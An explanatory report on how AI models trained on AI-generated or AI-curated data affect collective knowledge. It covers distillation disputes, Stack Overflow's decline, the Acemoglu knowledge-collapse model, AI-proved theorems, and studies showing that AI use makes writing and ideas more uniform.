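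Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

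Both sides of the dispute assume that distillation works. But distillation usually passes knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one, so its success is little evidence of what happens when models of similar strength learn from each other for many generations. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that small distilled models often fail on rare facts, which is where the theory predicts losses.

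### When people choose which outputs to keep

People have selected much of the machine-made text and imagery online. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and a user who likes one can ask for a larger version. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when later models train on data selected in this way.

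Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model produces output *x*, and *r*(*x*) a score for how much users like it. If users choose from a large number of candidates each time, the next model's probabilities are proportional to

*p*(*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*)).

After *t* rounds of selection, the odds between two outputs have changed by a factor of e^(*t* × the difference in their scores). In the earlier sycophancy example, replies that agreed with the user scored about 0.2 higher because raters mildly preferred them. Ten rounds would raise such replies from 50% to 88% of the total, the same increase that preference training produced with a penalty weight of 0.1. Thirty rounds would raise them above 99%. Each further round has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight, which ordinary preference training holds fixed.

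In the long run, only the highest-scoring outputs remain. Users may be pleased with each one, but the variety is lost. Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing real data into every round limits the drift while still raising the average score. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting preferences, so that no single preference determines the selection in every round.

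Human selection can also backfire when models learn from each other. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied pairs of models that exchange data, such as one that captions images and one that makes images from captions. When a single model learns from its own output, more human selection consistently brings that output closer to what users want. With two models, selection on the first also affects the second, whose output then feeds back into the first and can leave it further from its own users' preferences.

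Models often select the training text as well. In *Model Autophagy Analysis to Explicate Self-consumption within Human-AI Interactions*, Yang, Ali and colleagues (2024) had six models and 50 people score answers to the same questions. The models tended to overrate their own answers and underrate human ones, so a filter built on them would favour machine text. The study used models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and newer ones may judge differently.

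### When users' tastes change too

These studies of selection assume that people's preferences stay the same while the models change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop that assumption. In their mathematical model, users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on those choices, and the users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

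If training uses only the chosen outputs, any output with a large enough head start can take over, and users come to prefer it. Suppose gardeners slightly favour answers about coffee grounds at first. The model produces more of them, gardeners get used to them and choose them more often, and the model eventually recommends nothing else. If barriers had started with a similar lead, the model would have ended up recommending only barriers. With enough fixed reference data in every round, the system instead settles at the same mixture wherever it starts. The researchers tested these predictions on image generators and GPT-2, but they simulated users whose tastes followed the equations, so they did not measure how quickly real people's tastes follow a model.

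The remedy depends on fixed reference data, and most work on model collapse similarly assumes a stable source of human text when measuring error. If people start to write as models do, a later model could predict their writing very well even though society as a whole knew less. Researchers call this loss "knowledge collapse." A clean archive from 2021 would keep the copper-tape tip in the training data, but it could not include the results of remedies that gardeners would have tried since then if they had not asked a chatbot.

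## Whether AI systems still depend on people for new knowledge

An archive of human text goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. The clearest figures on whether people still contribute come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that supplied much of what early language models learned about programming. The site received 109,120 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

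### Programmers stop asking in public

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the yearly totals.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The question counts leave out deleted questions, so the count for a given month depends on when the query is run. PPC Land reported 1,442 for July 2026, but by late October the count for that month had fallen to 1,175. The counts also don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

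Monthly questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half between the peak month in 2014 and the launch of ChatGPT. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which moderators quickly closed questions as duplicates and regulars were rude to beginners. The totals alone therefore can't show how much of the decline AI caused.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The average fall over the six months was smaller,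 at 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound, since some users of the other sites must have turned to ChatGPT too.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among new users and among people with more than 100 earlier posts, which makes the loss more serious than if only beginners' questions had disappeared. Readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed. A later University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. It found that those with high reputations, which users earn from other people's votes, withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

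The remaining questions are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from topics on which the site already had a lot of material, where a model trained on that material should do best.

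These are shares of a shrinking total, however. If they held for the whole site, programmers asked roughly 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025. The same caution applies to a more hopeful result. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, which found that questions combining topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, after ChatGPT's release. By September 2026, the whole site was receiving fewer questions than that in a month.

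Stack Overflow's management disputes that the site is dying. The company says, in a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that 64% of the developers in its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to check AI answers. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but people who have left the site altogether were probably less likely to take it.

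Programmers may also have moved their discussions elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) looked for this by following about 38,000 freelancers from 2019 to 2025 on GitHub, where developers store code and discuss each other's work. Before mid-2022, a freelancer who produced more code than usual in a quarter also tended to review and comment on more of other people's work. That link then weakened by about 44%. Among 237 freelancers who answered a survey, it weakened around the time each person started using AI. It also weakened more for troubleshooting and requests for information than for first contacts with strangers.

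This fits the idea that developers now take such problems to a private assistant. But the link would also weaken if AI helped people write more code while discussing as much as before, so Jiang's result doesn't establish that public discussion on GitHub fell. Han and colleagues add that Reddit, where people socialise as well as get answers, has not declined the way Stack Overflow has.

### Wikipedia loses readers first

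The effect on Wikipedia is smaller and harder to detect. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles and measured how similar each was to the original. They then compared the half that GPT-3.5 matched more closely with the other half, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

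Articles that ChatGPT could imitate lost about 29,000 monthly views in their first six months, relative to other articles. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and was close to zero for older articles. The fall in views is only relative, because activity on the well-imitated articles barely changed while activity on the others rose. An earlier study of Wikipedia as a whole, which Lyu and colleagues cite, found no significant drop after ChatGPT's launch.

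Some Wikipedia editors write in order to be read, so a fall in readers may later reduce editing. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell by 8% in a year, while total visits rose because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) covers 25 years of the English Wikipedia. It found that immediately after ChatGPT's release, edits to project pages, where editors agree on rules and organise their work, fell by 22% relative to edits to articles. Edits to the discussion pages attached to project pages fell by 25%. The study found no long-term trend after this drop. Because it used articles as the baseline, it can't show whether people were editing the articles themselves less.

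### Blocks and licences

A site that loses visitors to chatbots can block AI companies' crawlers, charge for access, or both. Reddit has gone furthest with charging. It earned $36 million from data licences in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly training on its content without permission. PPC Land reports that Reddit's executives have been considering whether the visitors Google sends are still worth the content Google takes.

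Stack Overflow has a weaker position because its contributors published under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a post if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. It still sells access to its data, and it partnered with OpenAI in 2024. But the value of such a deal depends on programmers writing new answers, and paying the platform doesn't give them a reason to do so.

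When websites block AI crawlers, models learn less even if people write as much as ever. A gardening forum that blocks every crawler still serves its members, but the next model won't be trained on the experiments they describe there. A fall in the text available for training is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a society is losing.

### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar of MIT, shows how a society could lose knowledge even if every member uses AI sensibly. In the paper, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. For example, a gardener needs to know which slug remedies work and how damp the lettuce bed is.

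A gardener who experiments learns about their own garden and also adds a little to what everyone knows about slugs. That general knowledge mostly benefits other people, so the gardener considers only the value of knowing the garden better when deciding how much effort to make. In the model, AI advice concerns only the person's own circumstances. The more accurate the advice is, the less a gardener gains from experimenting, and the less the gardener adds to general knowledge.

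The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the community's best estimate of something that keeps changing. Precision is one divided by the variance, so an estimate with a variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4. In each period, people's experiments add *k* to the precision. Then the world changes, as when a new pest arrives or the springs get warmer, and this adds *S* to the variance. The next period's stock is therefore

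*X*′ = 1 / (*S* + 1/(*X* + *k*)).

If *k* is constant, the stock settles at a steady level. When *S* is 0.1, the stock can never exceed 10, no matter how much people contribute. In the model, an estimate is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth, and the last column below is based on this threshold.

| Contributions *k* | Lasting stock *X* | Chance that the shared estimate is good enough |
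|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% |

Cutting contributions by 95%, from 2 to 0.1, eventually reduces the stock of knowledge by 73%. The stock falls from 3.58 to 2.69 after one period, 2.18 after two and 1.86 after three. A community could rely on its old knowledge for a while without noticing much.

### When the stock goes to zero

In the full model *k* does not stay fixed, because effort depends on *X*. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowing one's own circumstances is worthless without general knowledge. A gardener may know every damp corner of the plot and still lose the lettuce by relying on a useless remedy. Write P(*X*) for the chance that the general estimate is good enough, and P(*Y*) for the same chance with the estimate of one's own circumstances. Effort then pays in proportion to

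P(*X*) × (the increase in P(*Y*) from a little more effort).

When the stock falls from 3.58 to 0.95, P(*X*) falls from 94% to 67%, so the same improvement in *Y* is worth about 29% less. AI advice reduces the other factor because it raises *Y* directly, and when *Y* is already high, a bit more precision hardly improves the chance of being right. Accurate advice therefore lowers effort, which shrinks the stock, and the smaller stock lowers effort further.

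Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. If an already tiny stock halves, the community needs only a quarter of the earlier effort to keep it steady, because the contributions required are proportional to *X*². P(*X*) is roughly proportional to the square root of *X* at this level, so the reward for effort falls to about 71% of what it was. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to 0.71³, or about 35%, which is more than the required quarter, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to about 18%, so the stock keeps shrinking.

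When the elasticity is below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge ends up with the same positive stock of it, regardless of how much it had at first. More precise AI advice lowers that stock, but the stock approaches zero only as the advice approaches perfect precision.

Above 4, a community keeps a high stock of knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Otherwise it loses everything. As advice becomes more accurate, the high stock falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, the stock goes to zero from any starting level. The change is sudden because the high stock is still well above zero when the two meet. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end state knowledge collapse. In that state, each gardener has excellent advice about their own garden but can't use it, because nobody knows what works on slugs anymore.

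### Better pooling and less precise advice

One remedy is for people to share their findings more widely. If ten allotment societies pool their separate notes, ten times as many people learn from each gardener's experiment, and *k* rises tenfold at the same effort. The larger stock then makes effort more worthwhile. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off, and it lowers the tipping point.

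*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents a related model of AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In this model, replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject, and a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning.

The more controversial remedy is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose by adding random error. Under a mild condition on how much people already know about their own circumstances, welfare in the model rises with the accuracy of advice up to a point and then falls. For communities near collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues propose two phases. The first withholds all AI advice until the stock of collective knowledge recovers, and the second permits advice with accuracy up to that point. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective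 knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center at MIT, Acemoglu's university, presents this as a policy option and calls the first phase a "temporary moratorium".

The case for a moratorium depends on the model's measure of welfare, which is an average over an endless future. Temporary losses don't affect that average, including the loss to a patient who needed accurate advice during the moratorium. A moratorium also works only if the community still has enough knowledge to recover without AI.

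A regulator would also have little room for error. When elasticity is above 4 and the pool of people is very large, the best accuracy is between 80% and 100% of the accuracy that causes collapse. Nobody has measured either level. Each user would also gain from getting around the limit, for the same reason that each gains from relying on AI.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The evidence from Stack Overflow supports the assumption that AI replaces some human effort, but it doesn't establish the elasticity, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. Monthly questions fell by 99% between November 2022 and September 2026, but the count measures how much people publish, not how much they learn. A programmer who fixes a bug with a chatbot may understand it just as well and never write it up.

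In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let contributions vary with effort raised to a power *β*, which makes the critical elasticity 4/*β*. If contributions vary with the square of effort, so that halving effort cuts them to a quarter, collapse is possible when the elasticity is above 2. If people still share almost as much when they study less, the critical elasticity is higher and collapse is less likely.

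The model's economy consists of identical people who each live for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people care about, and argues that including an older generation would change the results on stability. Real communities have retired programmers who answer questions for pleasure and gardeners who would test slug remedies whatever a chatbot told them. If such people always contribute 0.1, the stock can't fall below 0.95 in the long run, even if everyone else stops contributing. This rules out a collapse to zero, but at 0.95 the community's shared estimate is good enough only two times in three.

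Professional rules can have a similar effect. Doctors must train for years whether or not they expect AI to give them the answers, so the expectation affects their effort less than it affects a hobbyist's.

Much also depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. When *S* is 0.01, contributions of 0.1 sustain a stock of 3.11, nearly as much as contributions of 2 sustain when *S* is 0.1. Software changes fast, so an answer about last year's version may be wrong today, whereas most of what people know about slugs' habits will still be true in fifty years.

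The assumption that AI gives advice only about a person's own circumstances is the hardest to accept. A chatbot that recommends coffee grounds for the garden passes on general knowledge, whether right or wrong, and reaches more people than any gardening newsletter. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version of the model in which more accurate AI also pools people's findings better. The stock of shared knowledge still shrinks towards zero as accuracy grows, provided pooling doesn't improve too quickly. If it does, their result no longer guarantees a decline.

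### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

In all these versions of the model, new general knowledge comes only from people. That is no longer true where a computer can check answers, because developers can then train AI systems on the systems' own correct solutions. AlphaGo Zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues cite, learned Go by playing against itself, using the rules of the game to determine the winner. The same approach works in mathematics, because proof checkers such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language.

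In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers using the determinant's formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. The determinant is easy to compute, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent over ordinary numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean.

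A day after the first of these proofs, OpenAI released one that settled how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 9/4. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), so a system that could only summarise what mathematicians believed would have given that answer.

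These results refute the strong claim that models can only rearrange what people already know. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues judged that AI systems were far from matching people's ability to test beliefs and find things out, but that judgement has not held up in mathematics. People also had little part in some of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and the model solved or made progress on 372.

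Mathematicians still supplied the problems, the definitions and centuries of earlier results. It can be hard to establish how much a particular proof owes to living people. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then said the company had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

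A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Later models can use a proof that no person has read, but it adds to what people know only once some of them study it.

### What the machines' own discoveries change

Acemoglu and colleagues extend their formula to cover synthetic data of this kind. If machines add *m* to the stock in each period without human help, then

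*X*′ = 1 / (*S* + 1/(*X* + *k* + *m*)).

The stock can no longer reach zero. With no human contributions, an *m* of 0.1 sustains a stock of 0.95, the same as before, and an *m* of 2 sustains 3.58. Machine discoveries also raise human effort in the model, because a larger stock gives people more reason to learn about their own circumstances.

In this version, more accurate AI advice still reduces human effort and the stock, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace human knowledge. But they keep *m* fixed while the accuracy of advice rises. Progress in 2026 increased both, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

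In mathematics, *m* is now large and *S* is close to zero, since a correct theorem stays correct. If *S* were zero, the stock would never shrink, even if everyone stopped contributing. Mathematics is therefore one of the subjects least likely to suffer this kind of collapse, and success there is weak evidence about subjects in which facts change and no program can check the answers.

Programming falls in between. A model can run its code and see whether the tests pass, which is evidence that doesn't come from a forum. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a new software library may behave in ways its documentation doesn't mention. Stack Overflow's old answers carried dates, and readers commented when a solution stopped working. KIberblick considers it an open question whether models can make up for the loss of such material from documentation and code alone. Stack Overflow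 is testing a replacement, an exchange where AI agents post solutions and verify each other's. If it works, agents that find undocumented behaviour could record it for others, as programmers used to.

### Where no program can check the answer

News has to come from a person or device that observed the event. When Full Fact asked chatbots about new pictures and footage from conflicts, some of the models got the location wrong, and more training on mathematics would not have given them the right one. Sensors and satellites can replace some witnesses. They can record that a factory has closed, but finding out why usually means asking people who worked there.

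Local knowledge, such as whether coffee grounds keep off slugs, can be tested in principle, but the trials take time. Laboratories already automate some experiments, and an automated greenhouse could run these trials, but the result might not hold in an upland garden with different soil and slugs. Acemoglu and colleagues think their original model, which leaves out machine discoveries, fits best where checking is slow or costly, as it is here.

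People may still report these results, but to a chatbot instead of a forum. A gardener who writes "the grounds didn't work" in a chat provides the evidence the forum lacked. The developer can train on it if the gardener's settings allow, but nobody else can. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this could give the first successful company a lasting advantage, because its model improves from conversations while its competitors run short of public data. The public could then get the new knowledge only by asking the models.

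Taste is different because it concerns facts about people. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, but to learn whether readers like it, a developer has to ask them or predict their answers from earlier ones. The predictions go out of date as tastes change, so *S* is not small here. They also tend to favour whatever already pleased most raters, which may be one reason chatbots give a narrower range of answers than people do.

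Even a perfect prediction of people's values would not settle what they should do. A model might forecast exactly how many gardeners would accept slug pellets that also harm hedgehogs. The members of an allotment society would still need to decide whether to allow the pellets, because they have to live with the rule and can change their minds while they argue about it.

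## Whether shared models make people's writing and ideas more alike

Suppose there are ten equally likely plots for a short story. Two writers working separately have a 10% chance of choosing the same one. Now suppose half of all writers take one of two plots that a model suggests. Each suggested plot then accounts for 30% of stories and each of the other eight for 5%, so the chance that two writers match is

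2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.20, or 20%.

The plots a model suggests may be better than most that writers would have picked alone. If so, everyone who asks the model gains, but readers get less variety. Researchers use the term "homogenisation" for a fall in the variety of writing, ideas or views across a group, whatever happens to the quality of each person's work.

People's style, ideas and views can each become more alike without the others doing so. Allotment holders who have a chatbot polish their newsletters may end up with the same smooth style but still recommend different slug remedies. If they ask the chatbot only for remedies and write the newsletters themselves, they may recommend the same remedy in different words. They could use it for both tasks and still disagree about whether to ban slug pellets.

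### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, measured both effects in one experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third wrote without AI, a third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the rest could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

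Stories by writers with access to one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people writing alone, and those by writers with access to five scored 8.1% higher. Ratings of usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was, rose by 3.7% with one idea and 9.0% with five. The gains went mainly to writers who had done badly on a word test of creativity, and AI ideas hardly helped the most creative writers. With five ideas available, the less creative writers' stories scored 10.7% higher for novelty and up to 26.6% higher for how well written they were, which put them level with the most creative writers' stories.

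To compare the stories with each other, Doshi and Hauser turned each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity,

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. On a scale where that maximum is 100, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of its group, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. Those numbers look tiny, but the stories that people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points, so the shifts amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of the whole range. The stories were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, so writers had partly anchored on what they were shown. Offering five ideas instead of one improved the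 stories further but restored very little variety.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. But they offered participants no reward for standing out, whereas professional writers usually have one.

Other experiments have had similar results. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity among AI-assisted work. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random AI-assisted piece would be more similar to the rest of its group than a random unaided piece is to its own group about 59% of the time,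 compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that AI use made people's ideas more alike, most strongly when they had to solve a set problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less so in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed a small effect. In some experiments, people who had used AI still had more similar ideas on a new task without it than people who had never used it. This last finding is the least certain because only a few studies tested it.

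### Style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of style, drawing on more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The researchers scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores. The variance would stay the same if everyone's writing became more complex by the same amount, but it falls when plain and elaborate writing move closer together in complexity.

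Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them with neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or fix its grammar. They report that rewriting cut the variance by 21–50%, and nine of the twelve combinations of model, source and instruction in their table are in that range. In two others the variance fell by 16–18%, and in the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, it rose by 23%. The meaning hardly changed. Of the similarity scores between the embeddings of each original and its rewritten version, 87% were above 0.95.

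They also tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts published from 2018 onwards. The variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's launch. Only local news had a significant immediate drop, although SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes a sharp drop at the launch. The abstracts had already been growing more uniform for years, and the launch steepened the trend.

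The researchers then tested whether the AI-written share of texts in earlier months helped predict later variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for news, where editors already impose a house style. The Reddit result is fragile because it uses 20 months of earlier values from a series of only 83 months. The rewriting experiment is better evidence that models narrow style, because the model's rewriting was the only difference between the two versions of a text. The trends suggest that style has also narrowed outside the laboratory, though the mix of people posting may have changed as well.

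A separate analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that their articles became more alike in language and content. 刘 (2026) mentions the analysis in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* about a feature in *Nature*.

Writing style also gives clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from their texts, then ran them on rewritten versions. The programs' average F1 score, which penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases, fell by about six points. For age, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from random guessing. After the rewriting, the programs also more often mistook writers for older people, men or Democrats. Losing these clues protects writers from being profiled, but it also makes it harder for psychologists to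 find signs of depression in what people write.

### Ideas

People rarely accept a model's first draft unchanged, and their edits recover some of the variety. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini as they liked, and most of them asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with a narrator waking up somewhere. By the embedding measures, the model's first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted.

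In the story task, editing restored almost all the variety of wording, and the final AI-assisted stories shared no more words and phrases with each other than unaided stories did. But they remained more alike on most of the embedding measures, which capture meaning, narrative and tone. The pitches stayed more alike in wording too, perhaps because every writer had to mention the same camera features in at most 125 words. Across both tasks, 19 of 28 embedding comparisons showed significantly more similarity among texts by people who had AI.

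Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that this split is general, with models making wording more varied while ideas become more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 university applicants. Their proposal is compatible with the narrowing that Sourati and colleagues measured, since a single essay may use a wider vocabulary than its author would have used without a model, while a collection of such essays varies less in complexity.

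How much ideas converge depends on who supplies them. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working with ChatGPT, and measured how close each story was to the average of its group.

| How the students worked | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
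|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student plans, AI writes and edits | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and AI share every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI plans and writes, student approves | 0.779 | 0.592 |

The students' stories became more alike in genre only when the students left the planning to the AI. Those stories combined the most genres, an average of 4.1 compared with 3.5 for stories written without AI, but the mix was similar from story to story. Raters judged them less interesting than the stories the same students had written alone.

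The comparison between the three AI groups is sound because students were randomly assigned to them. The comparison with unaided stories is weaker, since every student wrote without AI first and may have been tired, practised or short of ideas by the second day. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model. Still, the students who merely approved the AI's work wrote more similar stories and finished no faster than those who did the planning themselves.

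### Switching to another model

People could restore variety by using different chatbots if the problem were limited to one popular chatbot. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. They had to list unusual uses for an object such as a fork, build a chain of words from a starting word, with each word prompted by the last, and name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Models and people scored about the same on originality, with the models slightly ahead on two of the tests.

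For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept one model from each of seven developers and measured the average distance between different models' answers, where 0 means identical.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Similar formatting seems to explain some, but not all, of the similarity between models' answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers to the first test, the gap between models and people shrank by half, from 0.28 to 0.14. They also compared five versions of Meta's Llama and found an average distance of 0.441 between them, almost the same as the 0.445 between models from different companies on the same enlarged set of objects. Switching to another company's model therefore added hardly more variety than switching to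 another version of Llama.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes a large test using open-ended questions that found an "Artificial Hivemind", in which each model repeated itself and different models resembled each other even more strongly.

### Customs, facts and views

A shared style may do harm when it is somebody else's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment with 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. They wrote about their favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and drafted an email asking for leave. As they typed, just over half of them saw suggestions from a language model in grey text, which they could accept with one key.

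The model tended to suggest pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Even so, suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' essays, compared with 42% in the Americans'. The Indian participants had to alter accepted suggestions more often than the Americans did, and each accepted suggestion saved them less time. The study reports that essays became more alike within each country, that the Indian participants' phrasing moved towards the Americans', and that descriptions of Diwali became generic.

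A person who accepts "pizza" has changed their answer to the question as well as their style. The essays don't show whether anyone's tastes changed. The groups were also small, and people who do paid online tasks in English probably know American culture better than most people in India.

For questions of fact, models' answers should be compared with what people would otherwise have read. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, ranging from nuclear weapons and racism to K-pop and historical events in 12 countries. They asked about each topic in 200 different ways, used another model to split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims, and grouped claims that implied each other. As a baseline, they processed up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic in the same way.

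They measured variety with a formula that ecologists use for counting species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*, then

diversity = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Diversity here is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the claims being measured. If a chatbot recommends four slug remedies equally often, the diversity is 4. If it recommends coffee grounds 85% of the time and three other remedies 5% each, the diversity falls to 1.8, even though it still recommends all four.

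Google's pages scored 3,110 for diversity on average, 18.7% more than the most varied model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. Wright and colleagues consider this difference a minimum because they had not exhausted what the search could return. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these figures it is about 16% less.) When the researchers gave models text from search results, the models' average score rose from about 940 to about 1,600.

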